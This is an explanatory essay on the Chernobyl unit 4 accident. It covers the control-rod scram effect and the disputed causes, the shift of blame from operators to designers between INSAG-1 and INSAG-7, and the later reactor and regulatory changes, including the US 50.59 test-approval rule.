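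When a control rod was fully withdrawn, its 4.5 m graphite displacer sat in the middle of the 7 m core, with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. The absorber was at the top edge of the core. As the rod moved down, the absorber entered the core and reduced reactivity at the top, but the graphite pushed water out of the bottom and added reactivity there.

A full insertion took 18 seconds, because the rods fitted tightly in their channels and the water slowed them. Seven metres in 18 seconds is about 0.4 m a second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to push the water out of the lowest 1.25 m. By then the absorber was only 1.25 m into the core. It would reach the middle almost nine seconds after insertion began, and that lowest layer after more than 14. Engineers call the result the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

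The size of this effect depended on how many control rods were fully out. The commission cited calculations, made after the accident, for three values of the reactivity margin. With a margin of 30 rods, the shutdown removed a great deal of reactivity from the start. With 15, the lowest the rules allowed, it removed less than one β in the first six seconds. With 7, close to the margin that night, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

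Reactivity is measured here in β, the share of neutrons, well under one per cent, that fission products release late, some many seconds after the fission. As long as a reactor's excess reactivity is below one β, its power depends on these late neutrons and rises slowly enough to control. Above one β, the prompt neutrons are enough to make the chain reaction grow on their own, and the power can multiply many times within a second. In unit 4, turning all the water to steam would have added four to five β.

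The original design would not have had this flaw. In the 1965 draft, the absorber and displacer were each 7 m long and covered the whole core, and 68 rods were reserved for emergencies. Later versions shortened the absorber to 6 m and then to 5 m, and second-generation units such as unit 4 had only 24 emergency rods. According to the commission, the minimum height of RBMK core that could sustain a chain reaction by itself varied between 0.7 and 2.0 m. The reaction could therefore run away at the bottom of the core while the rods were shutting it down at the top.

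### Why two peaks made it worse

When a core's power peaks in the middle, few neutrons reach the bottom 1.25 m, so it matters little whether water or graphite is there. Unit 4's power had two peaks, one of them in the lower half. The usual first estimate in reactor physics weights a change in absorption by the square of the local neutron density. If the density follows a single smooth hump over the core's 7 m height, the bottom 1.25 m carries 3.5 per cent of the total weight. If the density is uniform, the share is 18 per cent, five times as much. With a peak in the lower half, the effect would be at least of that order.

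This estimate assumes that the power distribution stayed fixed, but it shifted. The top and bottom halves of the core were nearly independent, so rods entering from above lowered the power at the top and raised it at the bottom. In the calculations the commission relied on, almost all the power ended up in the lowest 2 m. The water entering there was within a few degrees of boiling, so the rising power quickly made steam, which added more reactivity.

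The two-peaked distribution that the Soviet delegation described in Vienna implied a smaller void coefficient, because the fuel near the top and bottom of the core was less used. With this smaller coefficient, some analysts outside the Soviet Union struggled to match the published rise in power in their models, so they looked for another source of reactivity and arrived at the control rods. Soviet experts publicly confirmed the rods' effect in 1987.

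### What engineers had measured in 1983

Engineers had found it in November and December 1983, when they measured the rods during the start-up of two new reactors, unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and unit 4 at Chernobyl.

The start-up commissions proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw fully and redesigning the rods to remove the lower water column. In a letter that came close to describing what would happen in 1986, the Kurchatov Institute explained that when an RBMK drops to half power, the margin falls and the distribution of power over the core's height becomes distorted, and a shutdown may then add reactivity. The institute added, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

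Early in 1984, the design institute proposed that no more than 150 rods be fully withdrawn and that the rest be at least 0.5 m into the core. This limit never came into force. It was a poor remedy, because by the commission's estimate it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. The institute may have known of the problem even earlier. The RBMK also had some short control rods that entered the core from below, and the commission listed a February 1977 proposal to push these up during a shutdown, to offset the reactivity that the other rods added. This does not fit well with the commission's statement that the designers had not foreseen the effect. Most units, including Chernobyl 4, never received the 1977 change.

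Operators had probably seen the effect without recognising it. Dyatlov wrote that alarms for excessive power and for power rising too fast had come on after some earlier shutdowns, and that staff dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. The fast detectors that triggered the alarms had no recorder, and the system that recorded power was too slow to catch a short surge. Dyatlov had an interest in showing that the danger existed before his shift, but V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute also complained of repeated unusual alarms after shutdowns, and blamed the ministry that ran the plants for not investigating them.

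### How high the power went

The last useful instrument reading is the alarm at 01:23:43, which shows that power had passed 530 MW, more than two and a half times its starting level. Power figures after that come from models of the reactor.

The commission based its account on one by the research institute for nuclear plant operation, with institutes in Moscow and Kiev. That account starts from the reactor's state at 01:22:30, the time of the last full record. The outcome was sensitive to the starting distribution of power. When the modellers varied it by up to 20 per cent, total power after 6.5 seconds was either 31 or 64 times its starting level. From 200 MW, that is 6200 or 12,800 MW, compared with the reactor's nominal 3200 MW. In the same runs, thermal power rose by 400 or 1000 MW a second, too slowly to reach those totals in the time. The multiples therefore probably describe the fission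 rate, with the heat reaching the water later.

Three later models, which Abagyan's group compared in 1991, differed even more widely. The table converts all five results to megawatts. Its last column compares the power density at the hottest point with the peak at full power. The hottest point is taken as six times the average, as in the three later models, and the full-power peak as about 2.1 times the average at full power, as in the reactor's design figures.

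| Calculation | Times the starting power | Total power | Hottest point, as a multiple of the design peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's preferred model, milder case | 31 | 6200 MW | 6 |
| Same model, more severe case | 64 | 12,800 MW | 12 |
| Design institute | 3.5 | 700 MW | 0.6 |
| Plant operation institute and Kiev | 9 | 1800 MW | 1.6 |
| Kurchatov Institute | 80 | 16,000 MW | 14 |

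In the design institute's model, the fuel never gets hotter than in normal operation, so the reactor would have survived. The institute, which had designed the rods, therefore concluded that the rods alone could not have caused the accident and that something else must have contributed. The commission rejected this conclusion because the institute could not vouch for its accuracy and had found that small changes in the starting data greatly altered the result.

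None of the three models produced the alarms three seconds after the button was pressed. Dyatlov replied that the computer logged only whole seconds, so the real interval could have been almost four seconds, which would fit the Kurchatov Institute's curve. By the same reasoning, the interval could also have been little more than two seconds, though one printout does put the button at 01:23:39, which supports him. The models do agree that power fell for about a second, then rose and moved to the bottom of the core, and that the same reactor with the modified rods and a smaller void coefficient shuts down quickly.

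### From hot fuel to burst channels

Japanese engineers had found in experiments that reactor fuel begins to break up when it holds about 220 calories per gram, and explodes into small pieces at 320. RBMK fuel was slightly different, but the commission thought the mechanism would be the same. In its preferred model, between 5 and 40 of the roughly 1650 fuel assemblies reached the critical level.

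Fuel fragments touched water, which flashed to steam, and the pressure burst the channel tubes. The space around the core could vent the steam from only two burst channels, and the commission estimated that damage to three or four assemblies was enough to lift the 2000-tonne cover plate. As the plate rose, it jammed the control rods and tore the other channels. The circuit lost pressure, water boiled throughout the core, and the full void effect followed. The commission acknowledged that this part of its account no longer rested on calculation.

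The records broadly support it. Pressure in the steam drums rose much more on one side of the reactor than on the other, as would be expected if the damage began in one region. The reactor control engineer logged "severe shocks" at 01:24 and noted that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom. The commission put them about halfway down, where they would have been at 01:23:49 if they had moved at a constant speed. Most witnesses remembered two explosions.

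The sequence also explains why isolating the emergency core cooling system made no difference. The sensors that would have started it were in the sealed compartments around the large pipes, but the circuit broke inside the core.

### What set it off

In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute tested 13 proposed scenarios for the accident against the computer record. They included hydrogen explosions in three different places, sabotage, breaks in the large pipes or steam drums, a failed automatic regulator, a gross error with the manual control rods, steam forming in the pumps or valves and disrupting the flow of water, and gas from the emergency cooling cylinders entering the core. The institute worked out how each would have affected the instruments and found that all but one contradicted the readings.

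The commission explained that a large leak could have caused an equally severe accident, but the pressures and water levels in the steam drums would have been different from those recorded, and later inspections of the pipe rooms found no damage that could have started it. The pumps were closest to failure at 01:23:00, about 40 seconds before the runaway, and still had a margin. The only scenario left was the effect of the graphite displacers. The institute was the reactor's scientific manager, so this result went against its interests, which makes the analysis more believable. However, the analysis could only rule out scenarios on its list, and the commission still asked for a thorough study of the one that remained.

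According to the Soviet account in Vienna, the slowing pumps started the rise in power and the shutdown came too late to stop it. American calculations from the same Soviet data did not produce an explosion during the test, and neither did those in the design institute's own 1990 report. In 1992, INSAG judged that steam had probably added some reactivity as the flow fell and that the rods had probably made the decisive addition, but said it was "not known for certain" what started the runaway. It also questioned whether the answer mattered, since any of several weaknesses could have destroyed the reactor.

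Whether the rods or the slowing turbine triggered the accident hardly mattered for repairing the other RBMKs, but it does matter for judging the test. If the rods were the trigger, the slowing turbine contributed almost nothing in the last seconds, and Dyatlov was right that calling off the experiment at 01:23 would not have saved the reactor. The evidence mostly supports him. The recorded coolant flow was still close to normal, the calculated gain in reactivity from steam was tiny, and no alarm came before the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Steam was essential to the accident later, when the rods had already shifted the power to the bottom of the core.

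Konstantin Checherov, a Kurchatov Institute physicist who had worked inside the wrecked unit for over ten years, rejected this order of events in an interview with Perera (*A different view on Chernobyl*, 1999). He believed that the four pumps running off the turbine cut out because of low voltage 36 seconds into the test, that the sudden loss of flow destroyed the reactor, and that the order to shut down came only afterwards. One operator told Checherov that he had seen the sky through the roof before anyone asked him to press the shutdown button.

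The oscilloscope recorded both the shutdown signal and the loss of the pumps. The commission concluded from it that the pumps cut out six seconds after the signal. Checherov's 36 seconds may be counted from a different starting point. Abagyan's group also gave 36.2 seconds as the time the pumps ran on the turbine, but did not know exactly when the crew had pressed the button that imitated an accident and connected the rundown unit. The commission put that at 6.6 seconds after the valves closed. Counting 36.2 seconds from then gives a time just before 01:23:47, very close to the commission's time for the loss of the pumps. If this explains the difference, Checherov's figure is right but he has the order of events wrong.

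Perera also reported his view that the explosion was nuclear, with a force of 30 to 40 tonnes of TNT. That is 125 to 170 gigajoules, which the reactor would need ten seconds or more to release at the highest power in the commission's preferred model. The commission's calculations stop at the first damage to the fuel, so they cannot rule out a much larger surge afterwards.

It is still uncertain why the crew pressed the button. The Soviet report suggested that a rise in power may have alarmed them, but the commission found no sign of one and wrote that it "was unable to establish why". The computer had logged the signal but not the reason for it, and the foreman and the engineer at the controls had died. Dyatlov, who was in the room, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the crew pressed the button calmly because the work was finished, and he named two other witnesses, G. Metlenko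 and A. Kukhar. The four pumps ran on the turbine for another six seconds after the button was pressed, so the test was almost over. An ordinary shutdown at its end seems the most likely explanation, though it comes from a man whom a court had held responsible for the accident.

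## How the blame shifted, from 1986 to the 1992 revision and after

By the time a court convicted Dyatlov, the Soviet state had an official explanation of the accident, but some of its own specialists had disputed it from the first week.

### Two explanations by June 1986

On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov. According to the Shteynberg commission's report in the IAEA volume, the main record of these weeks, Volkov blamed the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics, not the operators. He thought that the control rods had added reactivity as they went in and that the large void coefficient had added the rest. Six years later INSAG considered much the same sequence the most likely one.

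On 5 May an official commission under A. G. Meshkov, a first deputy minister in the ministry that had developed the reactor, signed a different account. According to the commission, a mismatch between the flows of feedwater and coolant had interrupted the circulation, the fuel channels had filled with steam, and the reactor's power had risen out of control. By the end of May the designers of the circulation pumps had found that the pumps were never close enough to failure for this to happen.

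Around the same time, eight experts from the Ministry of Power, which ran the nuclear plants and employed their operators, listed the faulty rod design first among the causes. They also listed the positive void coefficient, the crew's breach of the 15-rod limit and the poor operating information. Another ministry had developed the reactor, so the experts had an interest in blaming its design. Volkov's letter is better evidence because his institute was the reactor's scientific manager, which gave him an interest in defending the design.

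Aleksandrov, who headed the institute responsible for the reactor's physics, chaired the council that decided at meetings on 2 and 17 June to blame the people who ran the reactor. The Shteynberg commission judged that the council reduced all the causes to staff errors and paid too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design.

In July the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, told reporters that badly prepared experiments had caused the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Turbine Tests Blamed for Nuclear Fire*. He called the test purely technical and said the fault lay in running it "without the necessary precautions". He offered no evidence but promised a long report to the IAEA by September. He said the test was meant to show whether the generator could supply the station for 40 to 45 minutes. He probably meant seconds, since the slowing turbine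 powered the pumps for 42 seconds that night. The newspaper quoted nothing from him about the reactor's design.

### The verdict of September 1986

In Vienna, from 25 to 29 August, the Soviet delegation gave a fuller version of the same verdict. It called the prime cause "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the unit's staff. INSAG then had one week to write its own account, with Soviet experts available to help. That account was the IAEA's *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

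INSAG attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors" and rule violations, and said the reactor's features had amplified their effects. It wrote that the operators had deliberately withdrawn most of the control rods, against the rules, and had switched off important safety systems. It also said that electrical specialists had provided the test procedures, that the station had gone ahead without formal approval from its own safety group, and that the reactor should have shut down automatically as the test began.

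INSAG did criticise the design, objecting to the positive void coefficient and to a protection system that relied heavily on operators acting correctly. It traced that reliance to the period when the RBMK was designed, when engineers trusted people more than automatic circuits. But it did not mention that the shutdown rods could add reactivity, because the Soviet experts had not told it. At least one of them, A. A. Abagyan, had reason to know, since he was among the eight experts who had put the rods first among the causes in May. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, named him and Legasov as the men who failed to report the effect in 1986. INSAG later conceded that its account would have been different if it had known.

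The rest of INSAG's evidence was also thin. In 1992 it admitted that it had not been able to examine the rules the crew had supposedly broken. It had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not looked for another. One of its errors was especially hard on the crew. The computer had not calculated the margin, but INSAG had written that the operator went ahead despite a clear computer warning, just before the test, that too few rods were left in the core.

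Later in 1986 the Kurchatov Institute repeated the Soviet verdict in its own report, but added that the violations had brought out deficiencies in the reactor and its rods. It also concluded in that report that only the effect of the rods fitted the recorded data. The Shteynberg commission cited this contradiction as a reason for reopening the question.

### The trial of 1987

In July 1987 a Soviet court in the town of Chernobyl convicted six men over the accident. It sentenced the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, its chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and Dyatlov to ten years each, and the other three to shorter terms. Five were plant staff and one was the state's safety inspector there, but none of the reactor's designers stood trial.

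Dyatlov had been in prison since December 1986. He had received burns to 35 per cent of his body and a radiation dose of about 600 rem on the night of the accident. The authorities released him in October 1990 because of his health.

The court reached its verdict about two months before Soviet experts first acknowledged publicly, at an IAEA conference, that the rods could add reactivity. The Soviet paper at the conference still upheld the official account.

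Psychologists working for the nuclear ministry studied the plant's staff and found them a mature and stable group, no better or worse than the staff of other plants. This does not excuse the crew's decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with the official account, which relied on an extraordinary series of violations. The Shteynberg commission contrasted the Soviet response with the American response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An operator there had also made wrong decisions, but he was not prosecuted, and the designers did not try to blame the staff.

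### The regulator's commission

The Soviet nuclear regulator set up the Shteynberg commission in February 1990, and the commission reported in 1991. It had no mathematical model of its own and worked from the plant's records, the operating and design documents, and other institutes' calculations. It checked whether the designers, as well as the operators, had followed the rules.

The commission found that the operators had committed four breaches, but by its own analysis only one, the low reactivity margin, affected the accident. It also found that the design breached nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety regulations. One article allowed a reactor in which a rise in power could add reactivity, but only if the designers guaranteed and explicitly proved that it was safe. The commission found no calculations of the relevant coefficients for the RBMK below half power. Another article required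 the shutdown system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably when someone pressed the button.

The designers also had to list every departure from the regulations and get authorisation for it. They listed none, so officially there were none to compensate for. Until 1984 the body that should have authorised them was a division of the ministry that had developed the reactor.

The reactor's safety case contained a more basic error, the claim that if the core lost its cooling water, reactivity would rise at first and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed a large gain in reactivity instead.

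The commission's conclusions are not quite consistent. According to the report's summary, staff errors started the accident and the design made the consequences disproportionate. According to the body of the report, the accident started when the shutdown button was pressed, which was a proper action. The commission's evidence fits the second version better. The commission criticized the designers, but it also called the regulatory authorities "just as lax", which suggests that it was not simply passing the blame from one agency to another.

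### What INSAG took back and what it kept

INSAG published its revision, INSAG-7, in November 1992. INSAG-7 relied on two Soviet reports, printed as its annexes, as well as analyses made abroad and a private communication from Dyatlov. It withdrew or changed several of INSAG's earlier claims against the crew.

| What INSAG held in 1986 | What it held in 1992 |
| --- | --- |
| Safety procedures forbade continuous running below 700 MW | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
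| The blocked two-turbine trip would have saved the reactor | The claim "seems not to be valid" |
| The operator's mishandling of the controls made the power fall to 30 MW | There was no operator error "as such" |
| The computer warned the operator about the rods just before the test | He probably did not know the margin |
| The extra pumps broke normal procedures | No document forbade eight pumps, but the flow through some of them was too high |
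| The crew broke the rule on the reactivity margin | They did, and the breach mattered more than INSAG had thought |

INSAG explained that the 700 MW rule came from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. The figure seems to have come from Dyatlov, who wrote that he had set it when he drew up the programme, for reasons unrelated to the reactor's stability. The plan at that stage included a check of the main safety valves, each of which passes 725 tonnes of steam an hour. By a rough heat balance, that much steam carries away 400 to 500 MW, so the check needed a power well above 200 MW. In Vienna, the Soviet experts presented the figure as a safety limit that the crew had broken. It became an actual limit after the accident, when new instructions for RBMK reactors set 700 MW as the minimum for steady running.

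INSAG did not withdraw its judgement of the crew's conduct and stated that the new report did not retract the old one. It wrote in its conclusions, "Most reprehensibly, unapproved changes in the test procedure were deliberately made on the spot". INSAG also called it "reprehensible" that the flaw in the rods had been known for so long and left in place.

INSAG also argued that having nearly all the rods out would have compromised the emergency shutdown even if the rods had been sound. An absorber at the edge of the core has to travel some way before it meets many neutrons, and these rods moved slowly. The commission's evidence weakens the further claim that any responsible crew would have known this instinctively. It noted that operators of the other main Soviet reactor type, the pressurised-water WWER, were free to withdraw rods fully. An RBMK operator would therefore have needed to be told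 that his reactor was different.

### Safety culture

INSAG used the idea of safety culture to cover both the crew's failings and the designers'. It had introduced the phrase in the IAEA's 1986 report, which called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement properly approved procedures and work alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures". In the same passage, INSAG recommended giving one senior member of the operations staff complete authority over a plant's safety. Dyatlov held nearly that position on the night of the accident, and he decided to continue the test.

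In 1991 INSAG published a separate report on safety culture, which the Shteynberg commission described as the dedication and personal responsibility of everyone whose work affects the safety of a nuclear plant. By 1992 INSAG applied the idea to designers, builders, managers and regulators as much as to operators. Its evidence about the operators included the long isolation of the emergency cooling system. For the others, it cited the 1983 measurements, which led to no change in the rods, and two earlier accidents, at Leningrad in 1975 and in Chernobyl's unit 1 in 1982. INSAG thought both accidents had exposed major weaknesses. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the one at Leningrad.

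Safety culture is too broad to explain the accident. It covers both the isolated cooling system, which made no difference, and the uncorrected rods, which mattered a great deal, without distinguishing between them. It is more useful as a correction to the 1986 verdict. INSAG assumed that the practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants, and if they were, a different shift might well have done the same.

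### Dyatlov's defence

In his 1995 article Dyatlov accepted the facts in the two Soviet annexes but rejected most of INSAG's conclusions. He wrote that the reactor failed to meet more than 30 requirements of the design rules and that its emergency protection had blown it up. He thought INSAG could not be impartial because it was bound by its first report and had taken advice from Abagyan and other Soviet officials who had ignored the reactor's known faults.

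Dyatlov admitted one fault by the operators, who had 8 rods left when the minimum was 15. He estimated its effect from a 1993 paper by N. Laletin, in which a change of 25 rods altered the effect of losing all the cooling water by 0.5 per cent of reactivity. The seven missing rods would then account for 0.14 per cent, while the reactor already had an effect of 2.5 to 3 per cent without the shortfall.

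The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the effect of the steam. By Dyatlov's own account, inserting the rods caused the explosion, and the commission's calculations for margins of 15 and 7 rods show how strongly that danger depended on the margin. The seven missing rods could therefore have made the shutdown weak rather than destructive.

His defence of the low power has a similar weakness. He denied INSAG's claim that the crew had been unable to go above 200 MW, arguing that nothing limits an increase in power when rising power itself adds reactivity. But he also maintained that the staff had not known the reactor behaved this way at low power, so this can't have been his reasoning on the night. The crew had already withdrawn nearly all the control rods to hold 200 MW, which supports INSAG's claim.

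Dyatlov's claim to have drawn up the programme also contradicts INSAG-1, which blamed the neglect of safety on electrical specialists having written the procedures. If his claim is right, the plant's senior operations engineer both chose the 700 MW figure and abandoned it, and nobody independent reviewed either decision. He knew that his figure had no safety meaning, but he didn't know how dangerous 200 MW was. This supports INSAG's insistence that changes be approved better than any argument INSAG gave.

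### Did the test cause the disaster?

People who say the test caused the disaster may mean that the slowing turbine triggered the power surge, that the test led the crew to put the reactor into a dangerous state, or that the accident would not have happened without a test. The evidence for each claim is different.

The Soviet delegation and INSAG-1 said the turbine rundown contributed to the accident. In 1992 INSAG still wrote that the falling flow of coolant was "at least in part the cause". Dyatlov replied that the rundown had "no bearing on the accident", because the automatic regulator could handle the small gain in reactivity. He pointed out that the Soviets' own power graph, which they gave the IAEA in 1986, showed no rise. The plant's records and the commission's analysis support his view that the rundown did not trigger the accident.

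His argument does not cover the hour before. At 00:28 the power fell to 30 MW in a reactor that was due to shut down for maintenance anyway. Under the plant's procedures for a planned shutdown, the crew was to lower the power to 160 MW and then finish with the automatic control system or the emergency shutdown button. Instead, they withdrew rods to raise the power again because they still had the turbine work and the rundown test to do. Without those measurements left to make, they would have had no evident reason to raise it.

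INSAG answered Dyatlov that the crew should have stopped when they could not get back to 700 MW, and that answer applies to this period. Whether stopping would have prevented the disaster depends on how soon they did it, and nobody seems to have calculated when the emergency shutdown became dangerous. If Malík's figure for the margin at 00:42 is right, a prompt shutdown had a fair chance of saving the reactor. The test was a cause of the disaster in the sense that the disaster might not have happened if the crew had abandoned the test early.

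The reactor could also have reached the same state without any test. In the commission's example, an automatic drop from full power to between 200 and 300 MW takes the margin from 26 rods to below 15 in about an hour. As a rough check, the xenon equations that describe 25 April give 25 per cent more xenon an hour after a sudden drop from full power to 250 MW. On 25 April a 30 per cent rise went with a loss of 13 to 18 rods, so a 25 per cent rise would remove about 11 to 15 rods and leave a margin of 11 to 15, close to the commission's estimate. The margin would reach 7 rods between 80 minutes and two hours after the drop, though cooler graphite and the loss of steam would probably make it fall faster. A crew that shut down promptly at 15 rods would still have had a working, if weak, emergency shutdown, but the crew had no gauge for the margin and nobody had told them that the shutdown depended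 on it.

A milder accident had happened at Leningrad in November 1975. It released radioactivity, and before it the staff had run the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but the Shteynberg commission found this unconvincing and noted that the ministry's own experts had blamed the reactor's characteristics. The commission also thought that a relief valve stuck open at low power could cause a runaway even with a permitted margin. Still, INSAG counted more than 100 years of RBMK operation before 1986, during which no unplanned drop in power had destroyed a reactor. The commission showed that an accident could happen without a test, but it had no estimate of how likely one was.

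Volkov and Dyatlov also argued that the reactor could not have survived the design basis accident. Neither published a full calculation, but the safety case's error about the loss of cooling water gives their claim some support. If they were right, the emergency that the turbine test was meant to prepare for would have destroyed the reactor, however well the rundown worked.

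## How the rules for testing reactors changed after 1986

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMKs running after the accident, and in 1990 they still produced nearly half of its nuclear electricity. Its engineers had to make them safe both in emergencies and when operators departed from their instructions, and they relied mainly on changes to the reactors. The United States had no RBMKs, and its regulator looked instead at how plants approve tests.

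### Changes to the RBMK

The quickest repair was a lock on the rod drives, which the Soviet delegation described in Vienna in August 1986. According to the magazine report that Wilson forwarded, the lock kept the rods at least 1.2 m inside the core. At that depth a rod had only about 5 cm of its lower water column left to displace. Its absorber was also already in the neutron flux, so it would reduce reactivity as soon as the rod moved. The design institute had proposed much less in 1984, and its proposal was not used.

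Engineers also raised the reactivity margin. The IAEA volume gives 43 to 48 rods for normal operation after the changes. Abagyan's group compared the old shutdown system at 15 rods with the refitted one at 30, which suggests 30 became the new minimum. The magazine reported a rise from 30 to 80, which matches neither source. Its reporter may have confused the margin with the 80 to 90 fixed absorbers that engineers were adding to each core.

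An RBMK starts with fixed absorbers among the fuel, and the designers had let plants remove them as the fuel burned to get more energy from each fuel assembly. With little else in the core to absorb neutrons, the cooling water became one of the main absorbers, so losing it added a lot of reactivity. After the accident, plants installed new absorbers, which reduced the water's share of the absorption, and switched to fuel with 2.4 per cent uranium-235 to make up for the neutrons these absorbed. According to Abagyan's group, the additional absorbers and the higher margin cut the effect of losing all the water from four or five β to about one. INSAG warned that plants would lose the benefit of the richer fuel if they used it to keep each assembly in the core for longer.

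The new control rods had longer absorbers and left no water column below them, and new drives cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. Engineers then added 24 fast rods, which move through gas while a thin film of water cools the channel wall. Full-scale trials at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants in 1987 and 1988 confirmed that these rods remove more than two β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. That is enough to offset the reactivity added when a modified core loses all its water, but it would not have been enough in unit 4 in 1986. The fast rods are therefore sufficient only if plants keep the added absorbers in the core.

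Other changes dealt with the crew, including the new 700 MW minimum and a numerical display of the operating reactivity margin in the control room. Neither INSAG nor Abagyan's group lists an automatic shutdown for a low margin. Legasov had said in Vienna that the designers considered one early on but thought the margin calculation was too unreliable to trigger it.

Before the accident, operators could disable some protections by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. Afterwards, the operating limits prohibited bypassing the emergency protection at power, and a bypass required two keys. These changes were a response to the Soviet account of 1986, in which the disabled protections were decisive. The second key would probably have changed little on the night of the accident, because its holder would have had no reason to refuse bypasses that the plant's rules allowed.

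INSAG relied on the word of Soviet experts for nearly all of this, and its appendix repeats "INSAG has been told" in item after item. But Abagyan's group published measured void coefficients for every operating RBMK, so measurements also support the most important change.

### INSAG's rule for a test that leaves its plan

Even with a safer reactor, a crew needs to know what to do when a test goes wrong. INSAG said the crew should stop, and resume only after "a carefully preplanned process" for judging any change. Someone must design that process before the test, so that tired operators do not have to invent it at the controls.

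At unit 4 the rule would have applied even before 00:28 on 26 April, because the power had already been reduced below the planned 700 MW. It would clearly have applied at 00:28, when the power fell to 30 MW. If Malík's figure for the margin is right, stopping then would have had a fair chance of saving the reactor.

INSAG applied its rule to a later moment, about 01:00, when the crew could not raise the power above 200 MW. By then the margin was below 15 rods and still falling, so stopping was becoming more dangerous.

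The assessment might also have missed the danger, because the people who knew about the 1983 measurements worked at the institutes, and it was past midnight on a Saturday. But the delay would have helped even if a reviewer had approved everything. After two or three days most of the xenon would have decayed, and a reactor brought back to 700 MW would probably have had far more rods in the core.

### How an American plant decides

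American plants already had a formal process of this kind. The rule on tests, section 50.59 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy, dates from 1962. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed how well the administrative controls at its plants worked. According to the NRC's *Task CH1*, the agency's staff blamed inadequate planning and review of the Chernobyl test and wanted better guidance for American reviews, a need they had identified before 1986. A working group formed in July 1987 helped the industry draft that guidance.

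The staff also proposed better ways of showing when a safety system is bypassed, because they thought such bypasses were a key part of the cause at Chernobyl. INSAG had largely abandoned that view by 1992. The staff's concern about low power looks better in hindsight. They pointed out that the accident had happened at low power but nearly all studies of reactor accident risk assumed full power, and they planned a study of low power and shutdown at the Surry plant in Virginia.

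The NRC classed these items as ways of improving its staff's knowledge, not as safety issues. In 2011 it confirmed that its generic issues programme would take no further action on the items about tests and bypasses.

The current rule, as printed in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online edition of the regulations, leaves the plant to decide whether a test needs approval. Its staff work through these steps:

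1. They compare the test with the plant's safety analysis report, the document that sets out how the plant behaves in normal running and in accidents. The rule covers a test if it would use any equipment outside the design limits in that report, or in a way that does not fit the report's analyses.
2. They check whether the test needs a change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. If it does, the plant must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before the test.
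3. They check the test against eight criteria, and meeting any one of them also means an amendment. Four concern more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two concern a new type of accident and a malfunction with a new result. The last two concern the design limits of the barriers that hold in fission products and the methods of analysis in the safety report.
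4. If the test passes all these checks, the plant may go ahead without asking. It must write down its reasons, keep the record for five years, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The NRC may learn of a test up to two years after it took place. The managers at Chernobyl also judged their own test, but nobody required them to answer specific questions in writing.

Under these steps, the Chernobyl programme would almost certainly have gone to the regulator, because it isolated the emergency cooling, which American technical specifications generally require to be available when the reactor is running. That would have been a good outcome, although the isolation had no effect on the accident. The later decision to run the test at 200 MW would have needed a new evaluation.

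The criterion on new types of accident might have failed at Chernobyl. An evaluator judges what is new by comparison with the safety report, and the RBMK's safety case wrongly stated that the reactor would shut itself down if it lost its water. An honest evaluator using that document could have concluded that the test created no new danger. The American rule guards against departures from a sound analysis, and it is much weaker when the analysis itself is wrong.

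### The revisions of 1999 and 2026

Until 1999 a plant needed approval if a test involved an "unreviewed safety question". This meant the test might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction, might create a new type of either, or reduced a defined margin of safety. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present wording, explains that the regulator dropped the phrase because people confused whether a change was safe with whether it needed approval. A strict reading of "may be increased" also covered any increase, however small, which burdened the plants with no clear gain in safety.

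The commissioners had directed that the new rule allow "minimal" increases, according to an NRC staff paper (1999). The NRC did not define the word numerically. An increase too small or uncertain to show that the probability has really changed counts as no increase. The increase is more than minimal if a change moves an accident into a more frequent class, for instance from not expected in the plant's life to expected about once a year. The rule took effect in 2001, after the NRC published *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

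The 1999 revision relaxed the threshold for approval but defined more clearly which tests the rule covers. The NRC wrote that plants should evaluate a test beforehand if it would put the reactor in a situation nobody had evaluated. It called such a planned test an "activity" to distinguish it from a "condition", meaning a fault that staff discover. By that distinction, the fall to 30 MW at Chernobyl was a condition, and running the test at 200 MW was an activity.

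In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the rule again, as part of a revision of reactor licensing more than 550 pages long. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), plants could use numerical estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking them. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC took comments until 31 August.

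Plants had asked for numerical standards in 1999 too. The regulator replied that the rule dealt with the accidents a plant is designed for, while risk estimates also covered more severe ones, so the rule would need more fundamental changes. Numerical standards are reasonable for a change to a pump or a valve, whose failure rates are well known. They are harder to justify for an unusual test, because a risk estimate covers only the reactor states that someone has modelled. If risk studies still concentrate on full power, as they did in the late 1980s, they would be of little use in judging a test like the one at Chernobyl.

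### How often reactor tests go wrong

The closest thing to a general record is a remark in the NRC's review after Chernobyl. The NRC wrote that plants successfully carried out thousands of reviews under the rule each year, but that others were inadequate, so some tests and changes it should have examined went ahead without its knowledge.

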